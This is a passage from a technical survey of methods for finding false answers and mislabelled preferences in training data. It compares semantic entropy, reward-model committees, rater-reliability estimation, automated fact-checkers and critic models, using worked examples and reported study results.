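The figure for factual errors is encouraging, but it is based on 14 cases, and changing the rank of one or two would shift it noticeably. The category also mixes false facts with bad arithmetic and claims that go out of date. One Alpaca answer correctly adds 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 to get 34, then divides by 5 and gets 6.4 instead of 6.8. A model may assign a low probability to that mistake for different reasons than it would to naming the wrong Nobel laureate.

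All the tests used T5, an old model family, in sizes from 60 million to 3 billion parameters. A newer model has learned many more facts, so a low probability from it should be better evidence of an error. Srey and colleagues' results on recent models support the premise behind the four scores, but those results come from finished models and do not cover probabilities recorded during training.

### Asking the question again

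*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) takes a different approach that needs no access to token probabilities. Its designers built it to check text that a model had just written, but it can check a crowd worker's answer in the same way. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, divides the procedure into three steps:

1. Have the model answer the prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens so that the answers can differ.
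2. Measure how far each fresh answer supports the answer under test.
3. Combine these measurements into one score.

The second step can compare the texts by measuring word overlap, by checking whether the same questions have the same answers in both texts, or by using a model trained to detect contradictions. According to *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), which builds on the method, the best variant in the original tests prompted a language model to judge whether one text supported the other. The method needs only a few fresh answers. When ChatGPT made the comparisons, reducing the number of fresh answers from 20 to 4 lowered the correlation with the correct ranking of passages only from 0.78 to 0.76.

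Semantic entropy uses the same kind of fresh answers but measures how much they differ from one another in meaning. As *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation, two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p, summed over the groups

The uncertainty measure is zero when all the answers agree and increases as they disagree more. If the comparison covers only the laureate's name, "It was Maria Goeppert Mayer" and "Goeppert Mayer, in 1963" count as agreement despite their different wording.

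Suppose a model answers the question "Who was the second woman to win the Nobel Prize in Physics?" ten times. Stored answer A incorrectly names Dorothy Hodgkin, and stored answer B correctly names Maria Goeppert Mayer. The table gives four invented outcomes.

| Ten fresh answers | Entropy | Supporting A | Supporting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Goeppert Mayer, 2 Hodgkin, 1 Meitner | 0.80 | 2 | 7 |
| 10 Goeppert Mayer | 0 | 0 | 10 |
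| 4 Hodgkin, 3 Goeppert Mayer, 3 Meitner | 1.09 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 Hodgkin | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Entropy alone can't distinguish A from B, because it is calculated without the stored answer and measures only how uncertain the model is about the question. For crowd-written data, it is more useful to count how many of the model's new answers agree with the stored one, and to use entropy to judge how much weight to give that count. If all ten new answers name Goeppert Mayer, there is good reason to flag A. But if they split 4, 3 and 3, the model evidently has no firm answer, and a flag means at most that a person should look the question up.

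*RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applies related ideas directly to demonstrations. It combines several models to detect faulty answers and uses the entropy of the responses to choose which examples to keep.

The count can also flag a label error. If raters preferred answer A to answer B, but seven fresh answers support B and only two support A, the label is worth checking. This requires comparing the fresh answers with both A and B.

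Long answers need to be compared one sentence at a time. Most of answer A is true, including its date for Marie Curie and its account of Hodgkin's work, so comparing whole texts might show a good deal of agreement. The claim about the physics prize stands out when each sentence is compared separately. But ten fresh answers that give only a name can't be used to check a claim about X-rays, so the prompt for them may have to ask for more detail.

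Sampling takes a lot of compute, since ten new answers for each of 50,000 prompts makes half a million answers, and semantic entropy can require up to 45 comparisons for each set of ten. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports an estimator that performs as well with 41% fewer samples on average. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes probes, which are small classifiers designed to obtain the same signal with less compute.

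### Falsehoods the model has learned

In the last row of the table, all ten fresh answers name Hodgkin. The check therefore passes A and flags B, and this wrong result looks certain because the entropy is zero. Scores from a training run would fail the same way, because a model that has learned the mistake gives Hodgkin's name a high probability and Goeppert Mayer's a low one.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much such cases impair detection. They took four models' wrong answers to trivia and science questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 answers repeated it. They tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models and question sets.

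| Signal | Errors that varied between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |

Semantic entropy detects errors well when a model's wrong answers vary across samples, but it is useless or misleading when the model repeats the same wrong answer. Token probability's performance drops less on repeated errors, but it was weaker than semantic entropy on varying ones. Larger models made fewer varying errors, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, the remaining errors may therefore be mostly the kind that these methods miss.

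The same problem occurs with graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which students had GPT-4.1 answer each question 50 times. At least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The students wrote their own prompts, and GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, but Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller, exploratory check of newer Claude models. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets were wrong.

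Rephrasing a question can expose some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes mistakes that disappear under rephrasing from mistakes that recur under any phrasing. A model may repeat a mistake even if it has learned something else on the subject. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models can make errors with high certainty even on questions where they have the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) reports that such high-certainty errors made up between 9% and 43% of all errors on facts the models had learned, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

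All these studies tested models' own mistakes, so they don't show how often a model shares a crowd's mistakes. Some overlap is likely, because Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training text may cause self-consistent errors, and a misconception common enough to sway most raters is probably common on the web too. If so, a model's uncertainty is least useful for finding the errors that adding more raters also fails to fix.

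A different model may not have learned the same mistake. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-14B made. However, Ding found that two smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than expected by chance, so a second model's answers are not fully independent evidence.

A false statement can also make later ones look probable. Once answer A has named Hodgkin, a model scoring the text token by token will give "1964" and "X-rays" high probabilities. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, observed something similar in text written by models. The models' uncertainty rose at the first false claim but fell by half within a single token, and semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the false claims that followed directly. This is a preprint by one author at a company, and it tested this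 signal only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Still, it suggests that a checker should read on from a flagged sentence, since the sentences after it may be false without being flagged.

### Truths the model has not learned

A correct answer can get a low probability because the fact appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) treats high perplexity on a true statement as a sign that the model lacks the fact, and uses perplexity to find false statements that the model rates as likely. If a question concerns a little-known chemist, the model may produce ten different guesses, none of which matches a specialist's correct answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that errors arise through ordinary statistical pressure wherever a model cannot distinguish false statements from facts.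 A model that cannot make this distinction also has little basis for judging a crowd worker's answer.

A model can also miss errors when the subject is unfamiliar. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), a model checked Amazon listings for wrong brand names, and most of its mistakes came from accepting unfamiliar publisher names as plausible. Running the model several times doesn't easily fix such mistakes. In a separate test of 200 pairs, the model gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99% of them, and a majority vote hardly improved its accuracy.

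False alarms are most dangerous when someone discards flagged answers without checking them. The flagged set will contain real errors, but also specialists' correct answers on obscure subjects, which are among the answers the model could have learned the most from.

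## Flagging by disagreement between judges

A checker can also get another verdict on which answer in a preference pair is better, and flag the pair if that verdict contradicts the stored preference. The verdict may come from a language model, one or more reward models, or other members of the crowd. None of these methods involves looking up facts, so a program can go through a whole collection cheaply.

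### Comparing a stored preference with other verdicts

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data, several of which use other judges. The simplest of those gives a language model the prompt and both answers, asks it to score each answer, and flags the pair if the rejected answer scores higher. Yeh and Li used a 2024 version of GPT-4o and put the two answers in random order, because their position can affect the scores.

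The reward-gap method trains reward models on the same collection that it checks. For each pair, it computes

gap = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

and flags the pairs with the lowest gaps. Yeh and Li trained eight models from different random starting points, averaged their gaps, and tried flagging the lowest 10, 20, 30 and 40% of pairs. It may seem odd that a model could contradict a label it was trained on. But it has to fit all the labels at once, so one that goes against the general pattern tends to end up with a small or negative gap. If training goes on too long, the model may memorise the wrong label and the gap will grow.

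The cut-off sets the number of flags, so that number can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong. Flagging the lowest 10% of 10,000 pairs produces 1,000 flags whether 50 labels are wrong or 3,000.

A committee consists of reward models that other developers trained on other data. Each model that scores the rejected answer above the chosen one counts as a vote against the label. Under majority rule, the program flags a pair if more than half the models vote against the label. Under unanimity, it flags the pair only if all do. Yeh and Li used six publicly available models that ranked high on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

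In the Nobel example, the raters preferred answer A to both B and C. Answer A is a polished account that names Dorothy Hodgkin, B correctly names Maria Goeppert Mayer, and C names Lise Meitner. The scores in this table are invented.

| Method | A chosen over B | Flag? | A chosen over C | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, scores out of 10 | A 4, B 8 | yes | A 4, C 3 | no |
| Reward gap, cut-off at 0.2 | 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1 | yes | 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3 | no |
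| Committee of six | 5 votes against the label | by majority only | 1 vote against the label | no |

All three methods check only whether the label favours the better answer, so they pass the second pair even though both of its answers are false.

The first pair is flagged only because these imaginary judges give more weight to the right name than to polish. A language model with the same preferences as the raters might give A 9 and B 6, which would seem to confirm the mistake. Reward gaps are especially prone to this problem because the reward models are trained on the same raters' choices. If the raters usually prefer polished answers, the model will score A well above B. The method is therefore better at finding one rater's slip than an error that most raters share.

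Requiring the judges to be unanimous, rather than taking a majority vote, flags fewer correct labels but misses more wrong ones. Suppose each of six models judges 80% of pairs correctly, independently of the others. A majority vote would flag 90% of the wrong labels and 1.7% of the correct ones. A unanimous vote would flag almost no correct labels, but only 26% of the wrong ones. Real reward models make many of the same mistakes, so a unanimous vote can be wrong much more often than this calculation suggests.

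### The Anthropic-HH committee

Anthropic-HH is a widely used dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, with one part about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked its labels with eight outside reward models and grouped the answer pairs by how many models agreed with the label.

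| Models agreeing with the label | Helpful part | Harmless part | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Majority rule would therefore flag about 26% of the collection, and unanimity would flag 7%. The models also disagreed with one another on more than half of the pairs, so the flags from a single reward model depend heavily on which model the checker picks.

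To understand the disagreements, Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each group and had three annotators judge all 160. The annotators could prefer the chosen answer, prefer the rejected answer, or rate both good or both bad, and they explained each decision. They agreed with the original label more often when more models did, which suggests that the committee's votes help indicate whether a label is correct.

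The researchers then read the explanations for three sets of unreliable pairs and identified six sources of trouble. In the first set, all eight models and most annotators opposed the original label. In the second, most annotators thought both answers were bad. The third comes from groups of pairs on which the annotators often disagreed.

| Source of unreliability | Models and annotators oppose the label | Both answers bad | Annotators disagree |
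|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good answer | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The 64% leaves out flagged pairs on which the annotators did not side with the committee, so it is not the share of unanimous flags that are right. It also comes from a sample of at most 40 pairs.

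Few of the mistakes that Yeh and colleagues describe concern facts. In one pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the chosen answer suggests asking the dog, while the rejected one suggests a bed and toys. In another, the user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks for other activities, but the chosen answer suggests board games again. Neither pair contains a factual error to correct. The only category of mistake that includes false statements also includes irrelevant ones. The study therefore measures general preference, and its figure of 26% is not an estimate of how many labels favour a falsehood.

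The pairs with two bad answers are more relevant to factual errors. The reward models had to rank one answer above the other even when both were bad, as they would with A and C. Yeh and colleagues recommend giving annotators a "both are bad" option, like the "Neither response is valid" option in HelpSteer3-Preference. They also suggest asking annotators to recheck labels that disagree with every model and assigning more annotators to pairs on which the models disagree with each other. In their own cleaning, they flipped the labels that disagreed with all eight models, treating that disagreement as proof that the labels were wrong.

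A small language model may be no use as a judge of Anthropic-HH. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) had five models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters relabel the collection. The models matched the original labels only 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. The largest, Qwen 3 14B, matched 90% of the labels in another collection, Nectar, so it can compare answers in some settings.

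Noisy labels are probably part of the reason, since Galatolo and Beloucif report that people agree only about 63% of the time on Anthropic-HH. But a judge that disagrees with half the labels would flag half the collection, which saves little work even if the flags are slightly better than random. Testing a judge on a small hand-checked sample would show this before anyone pays to run it on the whole collection.

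### Five open datasets

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses one reward model, FsfairX, to check five public DPO datasets. It reports a range for four of them and describes the fifth as less affected.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the preferences | Pairs that contradict the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | a mixture of more than seven collections | 20–30% |
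| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | a mixture of public collections | 20–30% |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | scores from GPT-4 | 20–30% |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | human ratings | 20–30% |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 pairs | correct code against code with planted bugs | fewer |

Only the HelpSteer2 figure gives much information about human raters, and even those raters didn't choose between the two answers. They rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and Djuhera and colleagues labeled the answer with the higher mean rating as the chosen one. Suppose a long false answer gets 1 for correctness and 4 for everything else, a mean of 3.4. A short true answer with 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but 1 for complexity and verbosity has a mean of 2.8. The pair would then be mislabeled even though the raters noticed the error.

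A flag is also weak evidence of a labeling error when the two answers are about equally good. FsfairX gave the two HelpSteer2 answers similar scores in most cases, and Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some preferences in these datasets are arbitrary or involve nearly identical answers.

FsfairX, which Djuhera and colleagues describe as independent, was trained partly on UltraFeedback, which is one of the five datasets and also part of TuluDPO. On those two datasets, the model was therefore partly checking labels it had learned from. The researchers repeated the comparison on TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model and found broadly similar score differences, though with more extreme values in both directions. But two reward models may make the same mistake, so we should also know how often such models prefer a true answer to a false one.

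### How well judges tell true from false

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly. For the factual part, GPT-4o wrote correct answers to general questions, then produced versions with false statements inserted. People checked that the originals were accurate and that the altered versions contained errors. Each correct and incorrect answer came in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. The researchers compared every correct version with every incorrect one, making nine comparisons per question.

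One question concerned Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48. The same answer with "quantum entanglement" in place of "quantum superposition" scored only slightly lower, at 4.47. Adding a few words of padding to the false answer raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct answer.

FsfairX preferred the true answer in 61.3% of the factual comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The other models in the overall top 20 scored between 55.8% and 78.6%. Across the whole test, which also covers mathematics, code and safety, FsfairX was right 71.3% of the time when both answers had the same style, but only 43.3% of the time when the worse answer had the more elaborate style.

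These pairs were designed to be difficult, so FsfairX probably does better on ordinary data. Still, a model with this record could easily account for much of the 20–30% disagreement that Djuhera and colleagues found.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report better results from newer judges. Their factual test has 475 questions from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Some of the inaccurate answers were natural mistakes, while others came from models instructed to make subtle errors. A judge succeeds only if it ranks the accurate answer first, so guessing would score 25%.

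| Judge | Type | Factual questions | Average over all six areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, 72 billion parameters | language model | 87.2% | 82.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | reward model | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | language model | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | language model | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | language model | 73.3% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | language model | 67.4% | 77.7% |

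A model's overall average is a poor guide to how well it judges facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a slightly higher average than Claude Opus 4 but scores 15 points lower on the factual questions. Choosing a committee from the top of a general leaderboard, as Yeh and Li did, may therefore bring in models that rank highly because of skills other than judging facts.

Choosing the best of four answers is harder than comparing two. Skywork-Reward-V2 succeeds only when it scores the accurate answer above all three inaccurate ones. When it fails, it has scored one to three of them higher, so its accuracy on single pairs must be between 84.6% and about 95%.

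Malik and colleagues used two language models to classify answers as accurate or inaccurate, kept only the answers on which both agreed, and checked some examples by hand. If both models accepted the same falsehood, the test could have counted it as correct, and a judge that also accepted it would have gained a point. The scores may therefore be too high for the errors that are hardest to catch. But the judges are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

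Even an accurate judge produces many false alarms when most labels are correct. Suppose a collection has 10,000 pairs, each with one true and one false answer.

| Judge's accuracy | Labels that favour the false answer | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 90% | 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 70% | 5% | 350 | 2,850 | 11% |
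| 70% | 20% | 1,400 | 2,400 | 37% |

With a 90% accurate judge and few wrong labels, two out of three flags are mistaken. Checking them is still worthwhile because the 1,400 flagged pairs contain 90% of the wrong labels. Flipping all the flagged labels automatically would fix 450 errors but introduce 950 new ones. In practice, many pairs contain two true or two false answers, and flags on those pairs have nothing to do with which answer is true.

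A judge that scores factual accuracy separately from overall quality needs the same testing on known errors as any other judge, because its score may reflect something else. Liu and colleagues examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity. The correctness scores clearly separated better from worse answers only on safety questions, where one answer was harmful and the other wasn't. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines rewards designed to train factual models and finds that they credit length, format or brevity. One of these rewards rose with the number of filler claims in an answer because it weighted factuality much more heavily than relevance.

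### Estimating each rater's reliability

When several people have judged the same pairs, they can also serve as judges of one another. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating how often each observer is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. In a simple version for preference pairs, it has four steps:

1. Take the majority verdict on each pair as the provisional answer.
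2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing that rater's verdicts with the provisional answers.
3. Work out the probability that each answer is the better one, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

With three raters, a shortcut shows why this can work. Suppose Vera, Will and Zoe judge the same large set of pairs. Vera and Will agree on 74% of them, Vera and Zoe on 58%, and Will and Zoe on 56%. If two raters are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂ and make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

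P(agree) = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Each rater's accuracy a can be rescaled as b = 2a − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for a coin flip. The formula then becomes 2P(agree) − 1 = b₁b₂. The three rates of agreement give products of 0.48 for Vera and Will, 0.16 for Vera and Zoe, and 0.12 for Will and Zoe. For Vera, b² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so b is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same method gives an accuracy of 80% for Will and 60% for Zoe.

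Now suppose Will and Zoe prefer A to B, while Vera prefers B, so the majority verdict is A. The probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072 if B is better, and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048 if A is better. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the vote, the probability that B is better is now 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.048), or 60%. The stored preference for A should therefore be flagged, despite the majority.

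The full Dawid–Skene model can also distinguish a rater who passes too many false answers from one who rejects too many true ones. This requires estimating more numbers for each rater, and there is often too little crowd data to do so reliably.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, the average annotator judged between 19 and 32 pairs. Suppose an annotator is right on 70% of 25 pairs. Even if the correct answers were known, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points, so the annotator's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 52%, which is close to guessing, to about 88%, which is excellent. In practice, the correct answers must also be estimated, using judgments from other annotators whose accuracy is just as uncertain. Any two annotators will also rarely have judged the same pair.

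Sparse data are less of a problem when a few people do most of the work, as in OpenAssistant, because their reliability can be estimated fairly well. Occasional volunteers remain hard to assess. The method can't be used if a collection has only one verdict per pair or doesn't record who gave each verdict.

Like majority voting, the method fails when most raters share a misconception. Suppose polished answers mislead Will and Zoe, who agree with each other on 90.5% of a set of difficult pairs, while Vera, who knows the subject, agrees with each of them on only 32%. The same calculation gives Will and Zoe an accuracy of 95% and Vera 30%. The agreement rates fit equally well if Vera is right 70% of the time and the other two only 5%, but the method normally assumes that most raters are better than chance. It therefore produces the wrong accuracies and counts Vera's vote for B as further evidence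 for A.

Replacing the raters with reward models would solve the problem of sparse data, because each model can score every pair. But models that all score polished answers too highly would distort the calculation in the same way. A more reliable safeguard is to mix in some questions whose answers an expert has already checked, because Vera's accuracy on those questions doesn't depend on whether Will and Zoe agree with her.

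## Checking selected answers and claims against evidence

A low probability or a dissenting judge can make an answer suspect, but someone still has to look up the facts to find out whether it is false. Partial fact-checking, which covers only the most suspect answers, has five steps:

1. Pick the suspect answers.
2. Split each answer into single claims.
3. Drop whatever cannot be checked, such as opinions.
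4. Search for evidence on each remaining claim.
5. Give a verdict on each claim.

Splitting answers into individual claims matters because most answers that contain a false claim are still mostly true. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. Only 4.3% of the claims in Claude Opus 4.7's answers were false, but the answers averaged 17 claims each, and 41.1% of the answers contained at least one false claim. The true figures may be lower, because an AI judge rated the claims and tended to reject ones that experts accepted.

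### Splitting an answer into claims

In the Nobel example, answer A names Dorothy Hodgkin as the second woman to win the physics prize. It splits into five claims.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | true |
| Dorothy Hodgkin won the Nobel Prize in Physics. | false, hers was in chemistry |
| Dorothy Hodgkin was the second woman to win the Nobel Prize in Physics. | false, it was Maria Goeppert Mayer |
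| Dorothy Hodgkin received her Nobel Prize in 1964. | true |
| Dorothy Hodgkin received her Nobel Prize for using X-rays to work out the structure of important molecules. | true |

The original says that Hodgkin received "it" in 1964. A claim has to make sense by itself, so whoever splits the answer must replace "it". The last two claims are true if the replacement is "her Nobel Prize" but false if it is "the Nobel Prize in Physics". The answer contains an error either way, but the second wording raises the number of false claims from two to four.

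Models usually split answers into claims accurately. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 claims that a model extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original, and another 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text. A more common complaint is that models split answers too finely. Each fragment requires another search and may lose a qualification that made the original sentence true.

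### Accuracy at each step

Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, had people carry out every step of fact-checking by hand so that automatic methods could be compared with the results. They divide the work into eight steps: splitting the answer into claims, making each claim understandable by itself, choosing which claims to check, finding evidence, judging whether each piece of evidence supports the claim, deciding whether the claim needs correcting, correcting it, and rewriting the answer. Ten annotators, from master's students to professors, worked in pairs, each doing the work alone before settling differences with a partner. The collection has 94 ChatGPT answers containing 678 claims.

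Annotating an answer of 50 to 150 words took 15–30 minutes with a tool that suggested claims and evidence. Without the tool, a 120-word answer took about an hour and a half. These times include correcting the claims, so someone who only needs to judge whether they are true could be faster.

| Step | Automatic method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | ChatGPT | same number of claims as people in 211 of 277 sentences |
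| Recognising sentences that state facts | ChatGPT | 81% correct |
| Finding evidence | Google search with automatic ranking | enough for a person to decide 439 of 661 claims |
| Judging whether evidence supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to a claim | a small model trained to compare texts | 61% correct |
| Giving a verdict | GPT-4 with Google search | finds 80% of false claims, but only 52% of its "false" verdicts are right |

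ChatGPT scored 81% at recognising factual sentences, below the 89% it would have scored by calling every sentence factual. It wrongly labelled 46 sentences as not factual, so any errors in them would have gone unchecked. When most of an answer is factual, dropping only obvious opinions and questions is safer.

The search worked worst on false claims, the ones that mattered most. It failed to find enough evidence to judge 76 of the 159 false claims (48%), compared with about a quarter of the true ones. This makes sense, because web pages mostly cover what happened and seldom contain denials of things that nobody else has claimed. Even after searching by hand, annotators could not settle 30 claims, many of them about specialist subjects or the private details of a person or company.

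A search can also find the wrong person. *R2VC* (2026), which classifies an automatic checker's mistakes, lists retrieving passages about a similarly named subject as the most common retrieval failure. For example, the answer "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1935" is true of Irène Joliot-Curie, but a program that opens the page of her mother, Marie Curie, will find a 1911 prize and may call the claim false.

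The last row of the table combines the earlier failures. Its two percentages give an F1 score of 0.63, the best that any tested checker achieved on false claims. F1 is a kind of average of the share of false claims found and the share of "false" verdicts that are right, and a perfect checker scores 1. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the trade-off remains. A checker that treats missing evidence as proof of falsehood will reject many true but obscure claims, so "not enough evidence" needs to be a separate verdict that leads to a further search, not a correction.

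The collection also shows that an automatic verdict on a whole answer can be unreliable. The researchers picked 55 of the answers because an automatic check found support for less than a fifth of their claims, but the annotators found errors in fewer than half of those answers.

### Newer automatic checkers

SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) splits an answer into small facts, runs a series of Google searches on them, and judges each fact from the short extracts on the results page. Later checkers try to do this with fewer searches or more careful reading. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares its own checker with SAFE and two others, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The searches column in this table covers answers averaging 465 words, while the other columns are averages that also include two collections of scientific text.

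| Checker | Searches per answer | Sentences that received a verdict | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 34 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| FastFact | 5 | 44.1% | 59.1% |
| ElementCheck | 21 | 80.9% | 64.8% |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to supported and unsupported sentences, so guessing scores 50%. SAFE scored only slightly above that here. ElementCheck's main advantage over VeriScore is that it covers more sentences with fewer searches. On general-topic sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and FastFact all covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore were about equally accurate at separating supported sentences from the rest.

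ElementCheck usually checks a whole sentence at once and breaks up only complicated ones. If part of a sentence remains uncertain, the program rewrites that part as a new claim and searches again. In a version that could do this for any sentence, searching again with a rewritten claim evidently helped more than retrieving more text in the first search. The second search raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%, whereas doubling the number of extracts from the first search lowered it to 11%.

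Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore takes about 104 seconds per answer on average, and that a newer version, which extracts and checks all the claims together, takes 23 seconds.

Harder claims require reading whole documents, which costs more. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on sentences from long research reports that AI systems had written. With GPT-4.1, SAFE was right on 55.9% of them and the researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, on 83.4%. DeepFact-Eval plans its searches, summarises the documents it finds, and goes back to them with detailed questions. It cost $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowered the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%.

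The 83.4% may be somewhat too high, because experts had revised the test's labels partly by considering DeepFact-Eval's objections to them. But the checker also did well on other tests. It matched 82.0% of the labels in *Factcheck-Bench*, and after re-examining the mismatches, the researchers put its real accuracy there at 93.0%.

At these prices, choosing which answers to check still matters when checking is automated. The answers in *Factcheck-Bench* average about seven claims each, so 10,000 similar answers would contain about 70,000 claims. Checking all of them with DeepFact-Eval would cost about $81,000, and checking only the 1,000 most suspect answers would cost about $8,000.

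### Experts who disagree

All these accuracy figures assume that people judge the claims correctly. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption by hiding claims with known verdicts among those that PhD-level specialists were checking in their own fields. Four in five of the hidden claims were unsupported, mostly because the researchers had inserted an error. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three successively stronger AI checkers. During these reviews, they switched from a wrong verdict to the AI's correct one much more often than they switched from a correct verdict to a wrong one.

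Research reports are harder to check than most crowd-written answers, but specialists also disagree when they check news. The fact-checkers in *NewsBench* had an agreement score of only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wilde and colleagues found that the fact-checkers mostly agreed about the facts but differed over how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly see a serious legitimacy problem in the structure of the UN Security Council, and it isn't obvious how many states would have to say so for the claim to be true. Anyone checking a collection should therefore decide beforehand how to treat rounded numbers, vague quantities and claims that are nearly right.

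### Critic models

A critic model reads a prompt and an answer and writes objections, each attached to a quotation from the answer. A person then decides whether the objections are right. This helps when a rater wouldn't have thought to question a sentence, and judging a specific objection is often easier than searching a whole answer for mistakes.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic model that OpenAI trained mainly on computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, recorded their changes, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew of at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had caught it. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT on these rankings, using much the same RLHF procedure as for InstructGPT.

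CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. But it also invented bugs far more often than people did. A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. OpenAI's method generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest reward score after adding a bonus for each passage it quotes. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, so whoever runs the critic can adjust it to trade missed bugs against invented ones.

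Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques found about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented bugs. They still reported more invented bugs than contractors who worked without a critic.

The test closest to checking crowd-sourced answers used ChatGPT's own training data, most of which was not code. The researchers ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating.

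The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, so the difference comes partly from picking worse answers and partly from helping people see the problems. Persuasive but false objections could also have misled some reviewers. The ratings measured overall quality, so the study doesn't show how many of the problems were false statements. It also didn't test whether a model trained on the corrected ratings improves.

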